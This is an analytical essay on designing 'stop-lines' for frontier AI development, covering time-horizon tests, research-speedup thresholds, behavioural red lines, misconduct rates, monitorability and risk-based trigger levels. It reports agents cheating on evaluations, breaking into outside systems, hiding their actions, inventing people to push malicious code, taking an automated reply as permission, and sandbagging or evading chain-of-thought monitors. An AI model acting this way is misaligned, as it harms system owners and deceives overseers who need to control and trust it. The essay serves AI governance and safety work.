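This is a bigger problem for forecasts than for stop-lines. A stop-line at a 40-hour horizon can work even if agents that reach it can't do 40 hours of real research, as long as they reach it before they become dangerous. But whoever chooses the number has to know roughly how the test relates to real work.

### How to score cheating

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores the cheating attempts.

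| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result for a line at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but under a stop-line it would give developers a reason not to correct the cheating. If an agent cheats on tasks it could have completed honestly, its measured horizon falls, which would benefit a developer close to the line. Counting the attempts as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do, and discarding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The best rule is probably to fix the loophole and repeat the task. The stop-line should also specify which treatment applies when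 testers can't do that.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

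### One model in two harnesses

The choice of harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent must work out the rules and goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, both published on the day the model launched. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and summarises long conversations. A stop-line at 80% would therefore have halted work on Astra only if the test used the Provider Adapter harness.

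The adapter mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest moves as the record grew.

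Mixing harnesses makes comparisons misleading. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. ARC Prize now reports both harnesses for this reason. The Standard score shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the adapter score shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

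A stop-line should probably use the higher score, since a developer is free to run its agent in the better harness. Before anyone tests the agent, the rule must fix:

- which harnesses testers will use, and what memory and tools each one provides;
- the reasoning effort, the spending limit and the number of attempts;
- how long experts may spend adapting a harness to the agent;
- which score counts when the results differ.

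METR usually tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and then chooses a suitable one for the full test. This makes it less likely to underestimate an agent, but the amount of adaptation can vary between models, and someone may build a better harness after the test. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels in a harness made by Nvidia. A score below the line is therefore valid only until a substantially better harness appears.

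### Lines on the speed of AI research

Some companies base their thresholds on how much AI speeds up their own research. They worry that better agents will help build still better agents, and that safety work will fall behind. A speed-up threshold is meant to detect this process directly, so that no one has to work out which tasks an agent must master before the process begins.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has two alternative criteria, quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model meets either criterion, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet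 a Critical standard.

Anthropic's line is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. This if-then commitment would halt work only if the company stopped to prepare those measures.

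In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this line, and METR spent 11 weeks checking. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated the overall acceleration at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed around 80% of it to AI. Cotra thought the company had already crossed its threshold, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

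The line falls within the range of 1.3 to 3, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Other indicators gave very different results. In informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

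Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A line that covered only public models would have missed that difference. Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

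### Measuring a developer against its own past

A speed-up line compares a developer with its own past, so it fails the test of model independence, like the invented line based on a previous agent. If one company's yearly gain on a capability index rises from 6 points to 12 and its rival's from 12 to 20, only the first crosses a twofold line, even though the second is improving faster. METR acknowledges this problem in its Anthropic estimate. Infobae notes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal.

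Using one baseline for the whole industry, as Karnofsky proposed, would solve the first problem. The second problem is that nobody knows whether equal steps on a capability scale represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has this property. Suppose an agent's time horizon grows from 1 hour to 2 in four months, and from 2 hours to 4 in the next four. Progress has doubled in speed if measured in hours, but has been steady if measured in doublings. A line at a fixed horizon avoids this difficulty, because testers only have to decide whether an agent is above or below it.

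METR has also tried a measure of research ability that needs no historical baseline. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the expenditure horizon, as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. Anyone could repeat such a test on any agent. But METR's test covers only one task, and its figures for human cost rest on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model, so the measure isn't yet a sound basis for a line.

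### Two thresholds without triggers

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds for research automation, based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A developer reaches Threshold One when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. The suggested indicators include how much code agents write autonomously, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them.

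No company will lay off half its researchers to run the test, but it can ask them what they would give up to keep their agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of team headcount, close to the half in Threshold One. These answers are opinions about a temporary loss, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's polls apply here too. The threshold also depends on the workforce, because the same agent could be worth more than half the staff at a company with weak engineers but less than half at a company with strong ones.

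Threshold Two concerns agents that can rapidly improve AI systems until they have catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to cause tens of millions of deaths. "Rapidly" might mean within a year. The threshold applies only if the agents can do this with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with no more human help than a few people with generic technical skills could give. Possible indicators include the pace of algorithmic progress, how much AI helps staff in controlled trials, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities.

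Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric for this threshold, because they expect such changes to be hard to predict from evidence specified in advance. They also call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds help developers decide which safeguards to prepare, but they would need measurements, trigger levels and a required halt to serve as stop-lines.

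### Does a fivefold line come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's speed-up criterion would let about three years of progress accumulate before it took effect. The post assumes that "several months" means six and that research speeds up at most fivefold. Six months at that speed would produce as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 pace. In OpenAI's example, a step that would once have taken 20 weeks takes four. About six and a half such steps fit into six months, which gives the same result.

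The rest must come from the period in which research speeds up to fivefold. If the speed rises steadily, it averages threefold during this period:

> Months of progress = 5 × months at fivefold speed + 3 × months of build-up

| Build-up from normal to fivefold speed | Progress if "several" means three months | Progress if "several" means six months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.25 years | 2.5 years |
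| Two months | 1.75 years | 3 years |
| Twelve months | 4.25 years | 5.5 years |

The three-year estimate is therefore right for a two-month build-up, too low for a longer one, and too high if OpenAI waits only three months. Even the shortest case allows more than a year of progress, so the criticism holds under any plausible reading. The other criterion, a superhuman research agent, could be met sooner because it has no waiting period. But according to the post, that would still be too late to act on, and OpenAI gives no way to test for it.

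The post contrasts this with Anthropic's stricter twofold line. Sustained for six months, a twofold speed-up produces only a year of progress. However, a smaller speed-up is harder to detect. The post cites an estimate of algorithmic progress whose 95% confidence interval spans a factor of about three. An error that large could easily hide a twofold change, but it doesn't support the post's suggestion that even a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error. METR got a narrower interval for Anthropic by using benchmark scores, but still couldn't place the company clearly above or below its line.

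### Halting at a two-month horizon

The post instead proposes halting when an independent body measures an agent's 50% time horizon on METR's test at more than two months. The threshold is based on how long a good researcher might need to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept. The post calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and says it may be too permissive.

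This line is better than one based on speed-up because it is set at the same level for every developer and outsiders can judge when an agent has reached it. But "two months" needs a definition, since it could mean about 350 hours of work, at 40 hours a week, or roughly 1,460 calendar hours. The post's estimate of about two years to prepare assumes that horizons double every 3.5 months. If the starting point is Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, that estimate is correct for calendar hours, but an agent would reach 350 hours in about 17 months. If horizons are already 40 hours, as the November reports suggest, and double every 3.6 months, agents could reach 350 hours in about 11 months.

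Measuring such a horizon with 20 tasks of 350 hours, each done by three people, would also take 21,000 hours of skilled work, or more than ten years for one person working full-time. Testers would need longer tasks as well to set an upper bound on the estimate. They would probably estimate many of the completion times instead of measuring them, which would make the line less certain at the task lengths where it applies. A line on the 80% horizon would help somewhat, because it falls on shorter tasks that testers can time properly.

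The two-month line is also only weakly linked to the ability to write research papers. METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check, whereas a good paper requires judgement about which question is worth asking, so an agent might reach the line before it could write one. A precautionary line can be early, but agents may also become dangerous well before they reach this one. The line is too late if a twofold acceleration of research is already too much. METR found research at Anthropic moving about twice as fast while agents still worked mainly as assistants, and the best reported horizons at that time were nearer a week than two months.

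The independent body would also need stronger rights than METR has now. METR publishes horizons only for public models, has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every important release. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measured horizon. A stop-line has to apply before release, because a developer can use an agent in its own research for months before releasing it. The body would therefore need access to unreleased agents and the right to report a crossing without the developer's permission.

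## Lines on what an agent actually does

Policy writers usually use the term "behavioural red lines" for limits on what an agent does. Work halts when an agent does something on a short list, such as entering a computer system without its owner's permission, copying itself to a machine where nobody has allowed it to run, or deceiving the people who oversee it. These lines don't require anyone to infer how dangerous an agent is from how much work it can do, as a time horizon does.

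An agent can have a dangerous ability without misusing it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results might trigger a line on hacking ability, but they don't cross a line on conduct, because AISI built the network and asked the agents to attack it. The same acts would immediately cross a line on conduct if the network belonged to a stranger.

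Conduct lines are model-independent because they depend on effects and permissions. An agent that enters a server without the owner's permission has crossed the line, whatever its tokeniser, its harness or its developer's earlier models. The owner can often check this in the server's logs, without access to the model. But how often an agent crosses the line depends on its harness, instructions and opportunities, so testers can compare rates only under the same conditions.

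The main drawback is that the evidence may arrive after the damage. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, would therefore require developers to prove before deployment that their systems will not cross a red line. It concedes that developers probably can't prove this for many current systems based on language models. Taken literally, the requirement would keep most of today's agents off the market regardless of how they had behaved. A stop-line is less demanding because work continues until someone observes a crossing. Simulated tests can reveal some crossings before a real one happens.

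### Clarity, unacceptability and universality

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, lists three characteristics a red line should have. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that violations are severe harms that plainly conflict with social norms. Universality means that the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

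The article lists nine candidate lines and notes that some fall short. A line against advice on weapons of mass destruction is unclear because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. Lines against defamation and discrimination are not universal because the legal definitions vary between countries.

A line against break-ins works better, because a system with a login has an owner who decides who may enter. If the line prohibits only entry without permission, it needs no exception for security firms, which break into their clients' systems with consent. Public websites are the difficult cases, because anyone may read them but their owners may object to some kinds of automated use.

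A line on self-replication needs more careful wording. The Forum's version forbids AI systems to copy themselves autonomously, which could cover an agent that starts a second copy of itself to share a task. The OECD essay adds "without human approval", which exempts most of these harmless cases. It contrasts self-replication with power-seeking, where testers would struggle to distinguish an agent seeking influence from one that needs more computing power for its assigned work. For such cases, the essay suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then working through examples until few unclear cases remain.

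A line against deceiving overseers could use a clear definition. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. In one, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Whether that crosses the line depends on whether a user counts as an overseer. A workable definition might cover only cases where an agent makes false statements about its own actions to the people responsible for testing or monitoring it, or hides those actions from them. Disobeying an order to stop is easier to define. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a drill in which an operator tells a team of agents to stand down, then checks that they have lost access and stopped acting.

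The Forum's requirement of severe harm is a poor fit for a stop-line. The trigger level should be below the danger level, and a line crossed only when severe harm occurs has no safety margin. It seems better to require that almost everyone would object to the act, whether or not it did damage on a particular occasion.

### Wording a line on unauthorised entry

Here is an invented line:

> A developer stops training an agent if the agent gains access to a computer system without the owner's permission. The rule applies during tests and to unreleased models, whatever the agent believed and whether or not it did damage. An attempt counts as access if only a person or system outside the developer's control prevented it. An outside examiner decides whether this has happened, using the record of the agent's actions and the affected system's logs.

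The clause on attempts covers near misses. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance made the difference. With a less careful maintainer, the same behaviour by the agent would have led to a worse outcome, so an attempt like this should count as crossing the line.

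An attempt that the developer's own safeguards block is different, because the safeguards worked at least once. Halting after every blocked attempt would also give developers a reason not to look for such attempts. They should still record each one, since a rising number may mean that the safeguards will soon fail.

The AISI case also shows how easily a line can fail to cover the behaviour it is meant to stop. A line against escaping the sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent runs, would not have applied, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. A line against disobeying instructions would not have applied either. AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated network, but OpenAI notes in its account of the incident that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. A line against acting without the permission of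 the people and organisations affected covers the case, whatever access or instructions the agents were given.

A severity scale can then determine whether one event is enough. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a scale that graded only the harm done would put AISI's case near the bottom, because the maintainer refused the code. An illustrative scale for conduct might look like this:

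| Level | What the agent did | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exceeded its instructions, using only open systems and public information | A rate above an agreed limit |
| 2 | Tried to enter a closed system, copy itself without permission or deceive its overseers, but the developer's safeguards stopped it | A rate above a lower limit |
| 3 | Succeeded in one of these acts, or failed only because an outsider stopped it | One event |

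A rate makes sense for minor misconduct, which a developer may never eliminate. But the developer was supposed to prevent level 3 acts altogether, and a low average is little comfort to the owner of the system.

### Three incidents from 2026

In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of both companies' systems. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that an agent tried to hide its actions. The break-in would cross any sensible line on unauthorised entry. OpenAI also says that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible, so a line that applied only to released models, or only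 to agents with their normal safeguards, would have missed this incident.

Whether the Anthropic case crosses a line depends more on the line's wording. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during the company's cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet. If the line covers only knowing entry, someone has to establish whether Claude took the three organisations for part of the exercise. AISI faced the same question in its own investigation and reported mixed findings. Claude did cross the invented line above, because none of the three owners had given permission.

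The stop-line is a limit on the developer, so it applies even when the agent did what its testers asked in an environment they had wrongly left open. A developer whose agents break into three organisations by mistake has lost control of its testing. The agent's beliefs matter more for deciding what to repair. Better isolation may be enough if the agent mistook real systems for simulated ones, but an agent that knew they were real probably needs retraining.

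In the third case, Arab News reports that OpenAI agents searching US government websites found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. The commission said the agents had not accessed any non-public information. This would not cross a line on entry or the Forum's line on disseminating private information. It would cross a line against any publication without instruction, but halting all training over reposted public data would be excessive. On the scale above, this is a level 1 event that counts towards a rate.

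At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, which are credentials for requesting data, and collected only public information. Under a line based only on whether the data were secret, they did nothing serious. The line also needs to count using a credential issued to someone else as unauthorised entry, because an agent can't always know what a key will open until it has used it. With that clause, the agents may have crossed the line, depending on whose keys they were. Arab News also reports a claim by Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true and the website's own defences stopped them, it was a level 3 event.

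According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. Some of the material was as harmless as the reposted US data, but the agent crossed the line by breaking in to get it.

Existing reporting rules leave out much of agents' milder misconduct. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it because it did not consider the takeover a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the EU's code for AI developers requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The wiki case fits neither category cleanly.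 OpenAI's new disclosure framework is broader and can include incidents that cause no harm and are not part of a pattern. A stop-line based on the rate of misconduct needs records of such incidents.

### Choosing a denominator

OpenAI warns that its six incident reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs that produced the incidents. AISI gives that number for its July incident, which involved 122 runs across seven models. Every unsanctioned action came from Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

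| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 122 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Share of runs | 20.9% | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Actions per 100 runs | 40 | 6 | 16 |

If a line halts work when more than 10% of runs contain an unsanctioned action, the evaluation as a whole is below the line, but Mythos 5 is at twice the limit. Pooling models hides the worst one, so each model needs its own rate. Counting actions instead of runs roughly doubles the figures and gives great weight to one persistent agent, since most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort.

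Even runs were not fully independent of one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In the Hugging Face attack, a more extreme example, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files through an unauthorised board, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that about 700 of them joined the attack. Testers could record this as one incident or as 58% of agents. Both counts are correct, but the 700 agents influenced one another, so they should not be treated as 700 separate pieces of evidence.

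Counting violations per hour accounts for the length of a run, but it makes faster agents look worse. On AISI's simulated company network, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If each agent misbehaved once in 100 runs of that length, the newer agent would have 0.65 violations per 1,000 hours and the older one 0.23. The newer agent would look almost three times as bad only because it works faster.

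A rate measured per tool call, meaning each individual request an agent makes to its software, is even easier to distort. If an agent commits two violations in 100 runs and makes 200 calls per run, its rate is one violation per 10,000 calls. A harness that splits the same work into 2,000 smaller calls per run lowers the rate to one per 100,000. A developer near the limit could use such a harness to get under it without making anyone safer.

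In a test, the rate of misbehavior is probably best calculated per run of a fixed set of tasks, with fixed limits on time and spending. The tasks must give the agent a chance to misbehave, because a developer could otherwise lower the rate by adding thousands of simple exercises. In ordinary use, runs vary too much to compare, so a count of serious events is more informative than a rate.

### One test of two models

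AISI built a simulation to test for the kind of behaviour it had discovered in July. It gave agents cybersecurity challenges and measured how often they carried out an unrequested attack on software outside the permitted scope. The filters that normally block such activity were switched off. According to Help Net Security, pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never completed one. A stop-line at 10% of runs would have halted work on Astra but not on Sol.

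*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that some runs exhausted their budget before the agent could get past an early stage of an attack, so the figures could easily have been higher with a larger budget. The researchers also sorted actions into stages by hand after the runs, and GPT-5.5's result comes from a smaller set of runs. For a stop-line, the budget and the definition of each stage would have to be fixed in advance, because both affect how many runs cross the line. For example, a line at the first fake identity would catch more runs than a line at a completed attack.

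Unclear instructions explain only some of the behaviour. After AISI rewrote the task to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It had often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Under a line based on the target owner's permission, no reply from the agent's own operator could authorise an attack on someone else's software.

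OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. A 10% line on OpenAI's test would have halted Sol and allowed Astra to continue. Developers can train a model to avoid known failures, and it may then do well on tests that resemble those failures and badly elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

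A behavioural rate thus depends on both the agent and the test, so a common line needs an outside body to choose the scenarios and keep them secret. Even then, an agent may notice signs that it is in a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. The agent may then behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it believes that nobody can get hurt.

### When an agent becomes harder to monitor

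Every count of misconduct leaves out what nobody noticed:

> observed rate = true rate × share of violations detected

If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs and monitors catch 90% of those cases, the observed rate is 1.8%. An agent that misbehaves twice as often, in 4% of runs, has a lower observed rate of 1.6% if monitors catch only 40% of cases.

Much of today's monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and it stresses that the findings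 come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors.

The same overview calls Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But the flags can't establish an improvement unless the monitor's detection rate was about the same for both models. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that the models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI does have other tests in Astra's favour.

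Monitorability should therefore have its own line. Testers can measure it by having an agent commit planted acts of sabotage among harmless tasks and recording the share that a monitor catches. They must also hold the false-alarm rate constant, since a monitor that flags everything catches every act. Comparing Astra with Sol measures a developer against its own past, so a common line would instead require a fixed catch rate, such as the 95 in 100 used as an unlock condition in the first invented example. Testers should measure the catch rate with and without giving the monitor access to the chain of thought. The difference shows how much oversight would suffer if the written reasoning stopped being informative, and the rate without access allows comparison with models that reveal no reasoning.

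A poor result on this test is stronger evidence than a good one, because an agent that deliberately bungles its sabotage will look easy to monitor, and Astra has already shown that it can underperform undetected when told to. This is a reason to set the line early. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a loss-of-control tier that a model reaches when it can reliably evade detection across multiple evaluation methods. By then, testers could no longer trust the evaluations meant to place it in that tier. A line set at a modest fall in the catch rate would be crossed while the measurement still worked, but OpenAI's statement that Astra "can sometimes evade" its monitors is too vague to show whether that has happened. "Sometimes" could mean one sabotage task in fifty or one in three, and only the second rate would halt work if monitors were required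 to catch 95 in 100.

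## Setting the number and the safety margin

Someone who requires monitors to catch 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage should be able to explain why the number isn't 80 or 99. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from the amount of risk society is willing to accept. Whoever sets the line works back from that risk to a danger level, then chooses a trigger level far enough below that to leave time to stop.

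### From a tolerable risk to a danger level

Koessler and colleagues recommend a different use for each kind of threshold. A compute threshold should only be used to pick out models for closer inspection. A capability threshold should determine when a developer needs further safety measures, which may include a pause. A risk threshold would be the best basis for these decisions if anyone could estimate AI risk reliably. Since nobody can yet, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

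To set a stop-line, regulators or developers define the tolerable risk, map how a capability could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds that tolerable risk. In an example with invented figures, a developer makes 1,000 long agent runs a year. The agent attempts something forbidden, such as breaking into a stranger's server, in one run in 1,000, and containment fails to stop one attempt in 100. The tolerable risk of severe harm is 1 in 10,000 a year.

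> forbidden attempts per year = 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1
>
> escaped attempts per year = 1 × 1/100 = 0.01
>
> highest tolerable chance of severe harm per escaped attempt = 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%

The 1% limits how dangerous an escaped agent may be. To turn it into a danger level, someone has to estimate how the chance of harm rises with capability. Suppose a panel of experts estimates that chance at 0.1% for an agent with a time horizon of 80 hours, 0.3% at 160 hours, 1% at 320 hours and 3% at 640 hours. The danger level is then 320 hours, where the estimate reaches 1%.

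The other inputs must also describe an agent at the danger level, not today's agents. A more capable agent is probably better at escaping. If containment fails to stop one in 10 escape attempts by a 320-hour agent, the tolerable chance of harm falls to 0.1% and 320 hours is too high. Agents may also escape in groups, as when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a panel that considers only one escaped agent would then underestimate the harm.

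### How much risk is tolerable

Other industries offer precedents. US aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have two such limits, and operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

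The invented example uses the same 1 in 10,000 as the upper nuclear limit, but that limit is for the death of one person. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable risks ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Even at 1 in a million, the tolerable chance of harm per escape in the example would fall from 1% to 0.01%.

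Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators did, using company revenue to measure benefit, but a developer's revenue would leave out much of what AI might contribute to science. The Frontier Model Forum adds that aviation limits are based on accident data and well-understood failures, and that AI has neither. How much risk to tolerate is therefore largely a political choice, and governments have a better claim to make it than developers do.

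Whoever sets the limit must also specify what it covers. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million then replaced them, which left the total almost unchanged. If someone tolerates a 1 in 10,000 risk from agents as a whole, allowing the same risk separately for break-ins, self-copying and deception would roughly triple the total. The period matters too, because a one-year limit might leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

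### Inputs that depend on the developer

In the example, the number of runs and the quality of containment depend on the developer, and the rate of forbidden attempts depends on its agent and the work it assigns. If each developer did its own calculation, each would get its own line, and the line would no longer be model-independent. A developer that makes 10,000 runs a year may tolerate only a 0.1% chance of harm per escape, which puts its danger level at 80 hours. One that makes 1,000 runs but whose containment fails only once in 1,000 attempts may tolerate 10%, which puts its danger level at about 1,280 hours if the experts' estimates continue to rise at the same rate. Each developer would also benefit from optimistic estimates.

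A better approach would be to fix one set of inputs for all developers and turn them into operating conditions. Every developer would then have a danger level of 320 hours. A developer that wanted to make 10,000 runs would first have to show an outside examiner that its containment fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, which keeps the expected number of escapes at 0.01 a year. Better containment would allow more runs but not a more capable agent.

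The tolerable risk should also apply to the industry as a whole. If ten developers each run a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total is about 1 in 1,000. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each developer would be limited to 1 in 100,000, and the common danger level would fall to 80 hours. Koessler and colleagues note a related problem with the baseline. If a company may measure its contribution against the risk it expects from its competitors, it can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to theirs.

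They also warn that risk thresholds reward low estimates. One remedy is to bring in outside assessors, each of whom estimates only one step on the way to harm. In the example, separate groups could estimate the rate of attempts, the chance of escape and the chance of harm, preferably without knowing what danger level their answers would produce.

### Leaving room to stop

An agent that is below the danger level at one test may pass it before the next. Developers also need time to confirm a result and halt the work, and the measurement itself may be too low. The trigger level has to allow for all of this:

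> trigger level = danger level / (growth × error factor)
>
> growth = 2^((months between tests + months to react) / doubling time in months)

Suppose the danger level is 320 hours, tests take place every three months, and a developer needs one month to react. Up to four months can then pass between a test that the agent passes and a halt triggered by the next test. If horizons double every four months, the agent's horizon can double in that time, so growth is 2. If the true horizon may be 2.5 times the measured one, the trigger level is 320 / (2 × 2.5) = 64 hours. In the worst case, an agent measured at just under 64 hours has a true horizon of about 160 hours, which reaches about 320 as the halt takes effect.

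In January 2026, METR estimated faster growth, with horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.6 in four months (2^(122/89), taking four months as about 122 days), and the trigger level falls to about 50 hours.

For most of 2026, nobody could have measured an agent at either line, because both are far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The November update by Kinniment and colleagues may have made it possible to measure agents at these lines.

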